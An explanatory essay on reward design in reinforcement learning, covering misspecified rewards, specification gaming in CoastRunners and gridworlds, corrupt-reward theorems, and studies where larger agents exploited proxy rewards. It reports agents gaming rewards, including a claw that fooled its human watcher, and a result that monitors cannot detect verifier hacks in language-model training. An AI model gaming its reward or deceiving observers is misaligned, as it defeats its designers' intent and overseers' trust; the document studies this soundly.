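# Can reward design improve from training feedback alone? Evidence on misspecified rewards and specification gaming

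## Rewards, objectives and the loop that revises them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by rewarding what it does in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. A rule fixed beforehand, the reward function, gives each step a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total score. People write the reward function, and they seldom get it right the first time. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error, which means writing a function, training an agent on it, looking at the result, then changing the function and training again.

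Researchers call this loop iterative reward design. Language models now do much of this work, writing reward code and revising it after each round of training. If the reward doesn't match what the designer wanted, can training results alone correct it, or must a person state the aim somewhere in the loop?

### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained the agent on this score, assuming it would reflect racing well enough. The agent stayed in a lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught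 fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

The standard vocabulary fits this case easily. At each moment $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$ (where the boats and targets are), and the agent takes an action $a_t$ (a turn of the wheel, say), which leads to the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each action. One run of play is a trajectory $\tau$, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it,

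$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward function and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes late rewards count for less than early ones. Training adjusts the policy, over a great many trajectories, towards a higher expected return. Finishing the race appears nowhere in that procedure, so by the only measure that training used, the circling boat was a success.

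*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a boat race small enough to work out by hand. A boat moves around a track for 100 steps. Each step subtracts 1 from its reward, and entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction adds 3. A boat that keeps backing off an arrow tile and returning to it enters the tile every second step, for a total of 50 × 3 − 100 = 50. A boat that races properly earns the same. Leike and colleagues also measured net clockwise motion, which the agent never saw, and the boat that goes back and forth scores zero on it. They trained two well-known learning algorithms on the track, and both went back and forth. As they point out, a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it, so any correction has to come from the loop around the agent.

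### Intention, reward and score

The intended objective, the reward function and the task score are easy to confuse. The intended objective is what the designer wants the agent to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward function is the rule used to calculate the agent's reward during training. The task score is a separate measure of how well the trained agent did the task. Researchers also call it fitness or the benchmark score.

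*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 published methods into a common framework and illustrates the difference with a robot arm. The intention is for the arm to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward function might be $R = R_{\text{reach}} + R_{\text{lift}} + R_{\text{hold}}$, with one term for each stage. The task score is the share of test episodes that end in a successful hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8.

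In CoastRunners, the game score was both the agent's reward and the performance measure in OpenAI's internal benchmark for racing games. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) suggest two other measures, the boat's final position and its time over the course. A boat that never leaves the lagoon does badly on both. Using a reward function as a performance measure is also common in robotics. A benchmark environment usually comes with its own reward function (its reference reward), and researchers often use it to grade agents that trained on something else.

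Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and the intended objective. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but not the intended one. A reward function can be misspecified for a long time before any agent games it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution, far from the intended one, that a poorer algorithm would miss. A reward function that seemed adequate with one learning algorithm can therefore fail with a better one.

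### The reward design problem

It would be natural to conclude that the reward should simply be the task score. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argued otherwise, and their way of setting up the problem is still the usual one. In current notation:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

- $R$ is a candidate reward and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that the search may consider. When a language model does the proposing, that is roughly any program it can write over the variables of the environment.
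- $M$ is the environment. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure in that environment, with its algorithm, settings and training budget, and $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that comes out when this procedure trains on $R$.
- $F$ is the task score. It takes a policy and gives back a number.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, since two training runs on the same reward rarely produce the same policy.
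- $\arg\max$ picks out the reward with the highest average, and $R^*$ is any reward that attains it.

A reward $R$ counts as good if training on it produces a policy that scores highly under $F$. The return that the agent earns under $R$ does not appear in the formula.

Singh and colleagues showed why the reward function $R$ should sometimes differ from the fitness function $F$. Their agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry and nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. They searched 3,240 reward functions exhaustively. The simplest, which gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty, so it depended on thirst although the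 fitness function did not. The size of that difference also mattered, since some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far longer but led to less fitness.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) applies the same formula to reward code that a language model writes. In both settings, someone has to supply $F$. The formula has no separate symbol for the intended objective, so it reflects that objective only to the extent that $F$ captures it.

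### One turn of the loop

The formula states a goal, and iterative reward design is the usual way of chasing it. Take the cube again.

In the proposal step, a language model reads a description of the task ("Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker"), usually along with the environment's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. Researchers withhold the reference reward, so the model has no existing reward to work from. Some methods then check the code for errors, or try to weed out bad candidates before using any computing time on them.

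*Train.* A standard learning algorithm trains one or more policies on each surviving candidate, starting either from scratch or from the best policy of an earlier round.

In the evaluation step, the system records how often each trained policy held the cube, how the values of the reward's components changed during training, and what the arm looked like on video.

In the *selection* step, many methods keep only the candidate that performed best. Others keep a whole population or a search tree, in case a weaker candidate leads to a better one later.

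In the revision step, the language model receives the selected reward with the evidence about it and writes the next batch of rewards. If the arm lifts the cube and then drops it, the obvious edit is to increase the reward for holding it.

In the main comparison of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most methods generated eight candidate rewards per round for five rounds, so each search trained 40 policies. People who design rewards by hand, a process jokingly called "graduate student descent" according to the paper, try far fewer candidates.

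### What comes back from training

The selection and revision steps receive four kinds of evidence, which differ in how much human specification (any statement by people of what they want) they already contain.

| Feedback | In the cube task | Human specification inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Own-reward statistics | The return climbs while the component for holding stays near zero | Nothing beyond the reward under test |
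| A task score | Eight successful holds in ten episodes | The rule for what counts as a hold |
| A model's judgement | A vision-language model rates video frames against the task description | The description, plus whatever the model has absorbed from people about how such tasks normally go |
| A person's judgement | "It lifts the cube and drops it at once" | The judgement itself |

In the strict sense, "training feedback alone" therefore covers own-reward statistics and recorded behaviour, meaning raw video or logs that nobody has judged. In the loose sense, it also includes a task score. Many claims that a system improves its own rewards hold only in the loose sense, because a person wrote the success test and the loop uses it dozens of times. A model judge fits neither sense, because it compares recorded behaviour with a description that a person wrote. A person's judgement also fits neither.

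*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a method supervised if it uses the benchmark score during the search and unsupervised if it does not. By that definition, the variant of Text2Reward in which a person watches videos and types corrections is unsupervised. The label is reasonable for comparing methods on a benchmark, but it doesn't indicate whether people told the system what they wanted.

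Even a loop that takes only training feedback usually starts from a task description, which the model can reread whenever it revises the reward. So the strict question is what training adds to that description. Recorded behaviour shows all of the boat's circling, but recognising the circling as a failure requires some idea of what the boat was meant to do. Everitt and colleagues prove a related limit for agents whose observed reward may be corrupt.

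Judgements often arrive as preferences between two clips, whereas selection needs one number per candidate. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each candidate $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}},$$

after which fitting means choosing the strengths that make the observed preferences most probable. Only differences in strength matter, and a lead of about 1.1 corresponds to winning three comparisons out of four.

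### Three ways for a reward to fail

*The reward is hard to learn from.* A reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise matches the intention almost perfectly. But a boat that steers at random may never finish, in which case every trajectory returns zero and the algorithm has no signal to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, and Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as shaping that went wrong. A safe form of shaping assigns a number (a potential) to every state and rewards the agent by the change in that number as it moves. Ignoring discounting, a boat that circles back to where it began then earns no extra reward.

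The learner also affects how hard a reward is to learn from. Booth and colleagues ranked thousands of reward functions by the task performance each produced, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. The new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones, so a reward that fails in one training set-up may work well in another.

*The reward conflicts with a sound task score.* The toy track of Leike and colleagues is a clear example because they built the hidden score to measure what they wanted, and the agent scores zero while earning the highest possible return. Experts make this mistake on simple problems too. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent on a version of the food-and-water grid, and 53% wrote rewards whose optimal policy was not the one the task called for. The experts tended to grade each situation by how good it seemed, but the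 algorithm adds up the grades over time, so a small reward that the agent can collect indefinitely may outweigh the goal.

*The task score itself disagrees with the intention.* OpenAI's CoastRunners experiment is an example, because the benchmark ranked agents by the same points that the boat collected in the lagoon. A loop that used the game score as $F$ would have kept this reward. If OpenAI had ranked agents by finishing time instead, the score would have been sound and only the reward bad, and a loop that selected on finishing time would have rated the reward poorly.

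More recent benchmarks have the same weakness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used two hand-written policies to test the reference rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. One policy hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as policies trained for the task. In a simulated care task, a policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's second reward, for the patient's preferences, but the comparison did not rank policies by that reward.

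## What training results can reveal about a wrong objective

Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent can learn when its reward may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot steps into the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor and the reading jumps to the maximum. If the robot relies on the sensor alone, it will rate standing in the shower above everything else it has done. A reward-design loop that sees only recorded behaviour and statistics about its own reward has much the same problem, so their results are directly relevant to iterative reward design.

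### True reward and observed reward

Researchers call the standard model of states, actions and rewards a Markov decision process. Everitt and colleagues' version, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has two rewards instead of one. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how good state $s$ is by the designer's intention. A corruption function $C_s$, which can differ from state to state, converts it into the reward that the agent observes:

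$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

$C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. In this model, corruption can have any cause, including a short circuit, a software bug or a badly written reward function. The CoastRunners boat is another example of corruption, because its observed reward in the lagoon is high while its true reward is zero.

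Regret is the true reward that a policy $\pi$ loses, over $t$ steps in a world $\mu$, compared with the best policy for that world:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu, \pi') - \dot G_t(\mu, \pi)$$

Here $\dot G_t$ is the expected total true reward. The agent knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any of them.

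### Every world has a mirror image

Suppose that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem then holds for any policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{\mu} \mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \max_{\pi'} \max_{\mu} \mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu, \pi')$$

However cleverly an agent learns, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy there is. The proof is short:

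1. Take any world and reverse its true rewards, so that a state worth $r$ is now worth $1 - r$. Change the corruption function to $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$, which undoes the reversal and then does whatever $C_s$ did. Every state in this mirror world shows exactly the reward it showed before.
2. A policy can react only to what the agent observes, so it behaves identically in both worlds. A step that earns $r$ in one earns $1 - r$ in the other, and over $t$ steps the two totals add up to $t$.
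3. Now choose the world with the widest gap between the best achievable total, $M$, and the worst, $m$. In its mirror world the worst behaviour becomes the best and earns $t - m$.
4. If a policy earns $G$ in the chosen world, its regret there is $M - G$. In the mirror world it earns $t - G$, so its regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. These add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. And $M - m$ is the most that any policy can lose in any world.

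Suppose the robot has ten steps to spend in either the shower, where its sensor shows a reward of 1, or the kitchen, where it shows 0.4. If the sensor works, those are the true rewards. In the mirror world, the true reward is 0 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen.

| Policy | True reward, working sensor | True reward, mirror world | Regret, working sensor | Regret, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
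| Always the shower | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Always the kitchen | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Five steps in each | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each policy's true rewards add up to 10 across the two worlds, as the proof requires. Both pure policies have a worst-case regret of 6. The even split has a worst-case regret of 3, which is half of 6, so no policy can do better when these are the only two possible worlds. More training doesn't help, because after a million steps the log still has 1 for the shower and 0.4 for the kitchen, and even perfect knowledge of the observed rewards doesn't reveal which world the robot is in.

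Changing who reads the log doesn't help either. A language model that revises reward code from returns, component values and recorded states would receive the same input in both worlds, so it would have no basis for revising the code differently in each. Lowering the reward for the shower would help in the mirror world but do harm in the other.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a closely related result for language models. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check (the verifier) accepts or rejects each response, for instance by running its code against tests. A hack is an accepted response that is wrong. They consider a hypothetical monitor with access to everything that training produces, including prompts, responses, verdicts, and the model's parameters and gradients. Which accepted responses are correct has no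 effect on any of this, because the verifier gives the same verdicts either way. The monitor therefore raises the alarm exactly as often when there are hacks as when there are none. Telling the monitor that hacks exist doesn't let it reliably identify them either. For any accepted response, there is some possible set of hacks for which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time.

Moya and colleagues then consider a weaker goal, which is to correct training so that it reduces hacks without identifying each one and without reducing correct answers. No correction based on the training record can guarantee this, even with extra verdicts from the same verifier, because the record would be the same if the hacks and the correct answers swapped roles.

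### Watching people instead of rewards

If the reward is unreliable, an obvious alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's behaviour to infer a reward function that represents what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this method has a similar problem.

We can describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases, so the observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly still has to split it into $p$ and $R$. Every reward function is compatible with $\pi$ under some planner, such as one that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

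The usual reply to this sort of result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and it doesn't rescue the inference. Among the simplest pairs that fit a given policy are these:

- a person who wants nothing and simply follows $\pi$
- a person who gets a reward of 1 for whatever $\pi$ does in each situation, and who grabs the best immediate reward
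- a person with exactly the opposite rewards, who always picks the worst immediate option

All of these accounts are about as short as a description of the policy itself. A sensible account of a person, with realistic wants and biases, is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally and state it as a conjecture. Even if a sensible account were short, reversing both its planner and its rewards would give another account of nearly the same length that fits the behavior equally well.

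In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player holds two kings, with a third king and two tens on the table, so only an opponent with the other two tens can beat her. She may call because she wants the money and has worked out that her opponent probably lacks the tens, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and has decided from his confident play that he has them. The second reward function is the exact negative of the first. Anyone who knew her would choose between these explanations by recalling how she acts elsewhere, but they point out that such readings already depend on assumptions about how people think. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people share them without having learned them from observation alone.

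This ambiguity is worse than the one that arises with a competent planner. If an expert plans almost optimally in a known way, as in the setting of *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward up to a potential, the same sort of term that can be safely added in reward shaping. The remaining ambiguity is harmless within the environment where the expert acted. Assuming that the planner has particular failings can also work. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers false beliefs and cognitive biases together with the preferences, though a few observed actions often fit several explanations. In both cases, the researchers had to describe the planner before they could learn much from the behaviour.

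### How much the theorems rule out

These results support only limited conclusions because they cover every possible corruption and every possible planner, including implausible ones. The mirror world, for example, requires a sensor that reports 1 for a worthless shower and 0.4 for a kitchen worth 0.6, and sensors rarely fail in such a coordinated way.

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure the robot's sensor works. Always choosing the shower then has an expected regret of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, while always choosing the kitchen has an expected regret of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The shower is the better choice, and this is consistent with the theorem. But that choice depends on the 90% estimate, which came from what the engineer knew about sensors. Under Bayes' rule, no amount of training will change the estimate, because both worlds predict the same data.

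The same goes for Moya and colleagues' monitor. Their theorem allows for truths under which a plainly valid proof counts as wrong, and a mathematician reading the responses would dismiss those at once. But she would be using her own knowledge of what a valid proof is, which the verifier's verdicts lack. Training feedback can be very informative to someone who already knows roughly what the task is.

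A weak assumption about corruption may not be enough, though. Everitt and colleagues consider an easy class of worlds in which the agent can't get trapped, it can stay in any state, good states are plentiful, and at most two states are corrupt. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. Both can still have a regret per step of $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 25 such states, that is 0.96 out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent can do this badly because it settles on one state and can't check whether that state is corrupt.

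Randomness offers some protection here. A quantilising agent finds all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays in one chosen at random. In the same easy worlds, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps regret below about 0.06 per step. Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid with up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each and a corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. With four good tiles, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, got stuck on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent averaged at most 0.38.

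This agent uses only reward feedback and an assumption that corrupt states are rare. It never identifies which tile is corrupt, so it limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward.

### Trusted states and outside reports

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the reward it observes in the shower is inflated, it never receives a conflicting value for the shower from anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative called decoupled feedback, in which the agent can receive information about one state's reward while in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should spend its day in the shower.

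Two states, A and B, are enough to show the difference. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Suppose an ordinary agent observes 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards could be (0, 1) if neither state is corrupt, (1, 1) if A is, or (0, 0) if B is. The agent can rule out only (1, 0). Now suppose the agent can observe both rewards from each state, and gets (0, 1) both times. The true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

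If at most $q$ states give corrupt reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, in which case the majority of reports must be right. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that can observe every state's reward in one of these ways learns the true reward function in finite expected time, as long as it can reach all the states it needs.

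People must guarantee either that certain states are safe, such as a laboratory with a carefully checked sensor, or that the limit $q$ holds. They must also produce the reports. Everitt and colleagues suggest using a supervisor's occasional careful evaluations, or stories that describe good and bad conduct in places where the agent isn't.

Majority voting works when errors depend on where the agent is standing, as with a wet sensor, but it can't fix a misspecified reward function, which contains the same mistake wherever it runs. Computing the CoastRunners score for the lagoon from twenty other points on the course would give the same high number each time. Correcting a badly written reward requires an outside report from a source other than the reward code.

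The timing of feedback can also help protect it from tampering. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent asks for feedback on a possible action in its current state, and may then take a different one. Because the feedback arrives before the agent acts, an action that would tamper with feedback can't distort its own evaluation. The method still needs someone or something to judge the action.

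A system may have the right evidence and still not use it well. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a game with two buttons, one of which paid a point. After four rounds, the reported payouts might flip, either because the buttons had swapped values or because the scorekeeper had begun reporting the opposite of every result. The models could not tell which from the reports alone. Nik Khah then added one independently verified result, which was enough to identify the cause.

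With this check, three large models recognised a false scorekeeper between 93% and 100% of the time, but they were much worse at recognising an honest one. Even when nothing had changed in the game, Qwen2.5-72B called the honest scorekeeper false 38% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 26% of the time, although both were nearly always right when the prompt stated the answer. For the Qwen models, verifying round 6 instead of round 5 reduced accuracy on honest scorekeepers by 24 to 35 percentage points, even though the two rounds are equally informative. These models date from 2024 and had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning, so their error rates may not apply to a current model that can reason before answering. In a loop that revises rewards, the corresponding mistake would be to discard a sound reward after a check had confirmed it.

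### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function, which every loop already has, as evidence about what the designer wanted. They interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. But a reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on the lava-free maps, so her choice of reward gives no information about lava, and the robot should be uncertain about it.

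To make this precise, let $\phi(\xi)$ be a list of features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights on those features. With $\tilde w$ for the written weights, $w^*$ for the intended ones and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, the assumption is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \; \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big),$$

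where the expectation is over the trajectories of a robot that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. In words, a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that she would actually like. The number $\beta$ sets how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round and gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. The exact calculation is usually intractable. One of their approximations has the robot work out how it would behave under the written reward in training, pretend that it had seen an expert demonstrate that behaviour $\beta$ times, and run inverse reinforcement learning on the pretended demonstrations.

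The robot then samples several plausible sets of weights and plans for the worst of them. Some of these sets penalize lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds with no lava in the training maps and 5% lava in the test maps. They also tested a form of reward hacking, using two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed on the new terrain, where one gave readings typical of grass and the other gave readings typical of the target. In the simple versions, where the robot had clean indicators for each terrain type, the method reliably avoided both problems. It also helped when the robot had only raw 50-dimensional observations and no indicator for lava, but it helped much less when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier trained without lava.

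This kind of caution has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs the right features, because it can't assign the correct weight to something its reward functions can't represent.

Inverse reward design relies on people more than it seems to. They provide the written reward, the features and the environment they had in mind, and the method assumes that they chose well for that environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and approximately solves the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues. In CoastRunners, the reward failed in the training environment itself, so inverse reward design would wrongly take the circling as a sign of what the designer liked. A written reward is informative because somebody who knew the aim was satisfied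 with the results, so the assumption is just as doubtful if a language model wrote the reward and no person looked at the resulting behaviour.

### What people leave behind

People also leave evidence of their preferences without writing anything. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is pristine, so people must have been walking around it, and the robot should probably do the same.

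Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It observes a single state $s_0$, the room as the robot finds it, and asks how likely a person with reward weights $\theta$ would have been to leave it that way:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The sum runs over everything the person might have done beforehand. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the observed room most probable, then adds the resulting reward to the one the designer specified.

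In one test, the specified reward covered only reaching a purple door, and the shortest route went through a vase. The vase was still intact, and a person who didn't care about vases would probably have broken it by then, so the algorithm inferred a penalty for breaking it and the robot walked around. In another test, the specified reward was zero everywhere. There were two apples in a basket near some trees, so the algorithm inferred that somebody wanted apples picked, and the robot picked them. In a third, a battery-powered toy train was running and one battery was missing, so the algorithm inferred that using batteries to keep the train going was acceptable. With either of two simpler methods, one penalising changes to the room and the other the loss of options, the robot also avoided the vase. However, it did not pick the apples, and it put a battery in the train only if the specified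 reward included keeping the train running.

The algorithm learns nothing about mistakes the person never had a chance to make. When Shah and colleagues moved the vase far from any route the person would have taken, an intact vase was no longer evidence that the person had avoided it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it wasn't given the person's starting point, because some of the possible starting points would have led the person past the vase.

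The inference also depends on how long the person is assumed to have been acting. Two apples picked in a few steps suggest that somebody wants apples, but two picked in a hundred steps suggest that nobody cares much about them. An unbroken vase is stronger evidence that somebody wants it intact the longer it has survived.

Here people unintentionally supplied the state of the room, while the researchers supplied hand-coded features, a full model of how the environment works, an assumption about how long people had been acting there, and a planner that chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say that nobody can avoid assumptions like the last one. The method also needs a place where people have lived or worked for a while, but most reward design happens in simulators, where programmers placed the objects.

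## How agents exploit a flawed reward while training looks successful

A learning algorithm raises the return under whatever reward it receives. A rising learning curve therefore shows that the algorithm works, but it can look much the same whether the reward is sound or flawed. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a collection of gaming examples, many of them from agents that trained successfully in this sense. One robot claw learned to hover in front of a ball so that the person watching thought the claw had grasped it. A simulated body used a bug in the physics to slide along the ground instead of walking.

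Even when a reward is nearly correct, a higher return does not generally guarantee more of what the designer wanted, so rising return is not reliable evidence that training is working.

### When a higher return guarantees better behaviour

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward that the agent trains on the proxy, and compare it with a true reward that represents the intended objective. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

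$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

The proxy is unhackable if no change of policy within the set can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

Suppose a cleaning robot can do nothing, clean the kitchen or clean the whole house, and its owner values these at 0, 1 and 3. The proxy reward is 1 for any day the robot cleans something.

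| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house | 1 | 3 |
| Toss a coin each morning: whole house or nothing | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy is unhackable on the first three policies because it distinguishes only between cleaning and not cleaning, and cleaning is always better. Adding the coin-toss policy makes it hackable. If the robot stops tossing the coin and cleans the kitchen every day, its proxy return doubles from 0.5 to 1, while its true return falls from 1.5 to 1.

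Coin tosses are a realistic example because a policy in reinforcement learning is a set of probabilities, and training usually changes those probabilities a little at a time. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Neither case is much use to a designer who wants a simpler substitute for the real aim.

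If policies can toss a coin at the start, they can mix the best policy with the worst, choosing the best with probability $p$. Under either reward, every other policy has the same value as one of these mixtures. Cleaning the kitchen matches the mixture with $p = 1/3$ under the true reward, since a third of 3 is 1, but matches $p = 1$ under the proxy. Any mixture in between, such as $p = 1/2$, is therefore better than cleaning the kitchen by the true reward and worse by the proxy. Such conflicts are impossible only if the two values of $p$ agree for every policy, in which case the two rewards give the same ranking. A longer proof covers policies that choose afresh at every step. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem either.

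With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but they are easy to miss. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a person cares equally about having a robot clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe because a clean attic would outrank a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

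A typical reward search ends with a few dozen trained policies, so a proxy could in principle be safe for choosing among them. Within each training run, though, the algorithm moves through a continuous range of policies, where the stronger result applies. The definition is also very strict, because a proxy counts as unsafe if any change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and the algorithm may never find such a change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their conclusion. The theorem removes the guarantee of safety, but experiments are needed to measure how often agents actually go wrong.

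### Larger networks and lower true reward

Skalse and colleagues describe *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an experimental study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), as the first peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking. The study used four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars among human drivers, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, trained agents on them and measured the true reward separately. In their main test, they increased the size of the agent's neural network by two to four orders of magnitude.

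| Environment | How the proxy differed from the true reward | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
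| COVID | No political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of game points | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

In one traffic task, a self-driving car had to join a busy road from a ramp. When smaller networks controlled the car, it merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Cars on the main road then didn't have to brake, so average speed rose, but the stopped car's passengers could not continue their trip. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, and the change was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions.

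They also varied capability through training length and precision of control. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. Larger networks had caused no such drop there. In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

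The insulin result is harder to interpret. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's health risk further. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the true reward to be the cost of treatment, from the viewpoint of a patient who can't easily afford insulin. A doctor might reasonably treat health risk as the true reward and cost as the proxy, and nothing in the training run would settle which choice is right.

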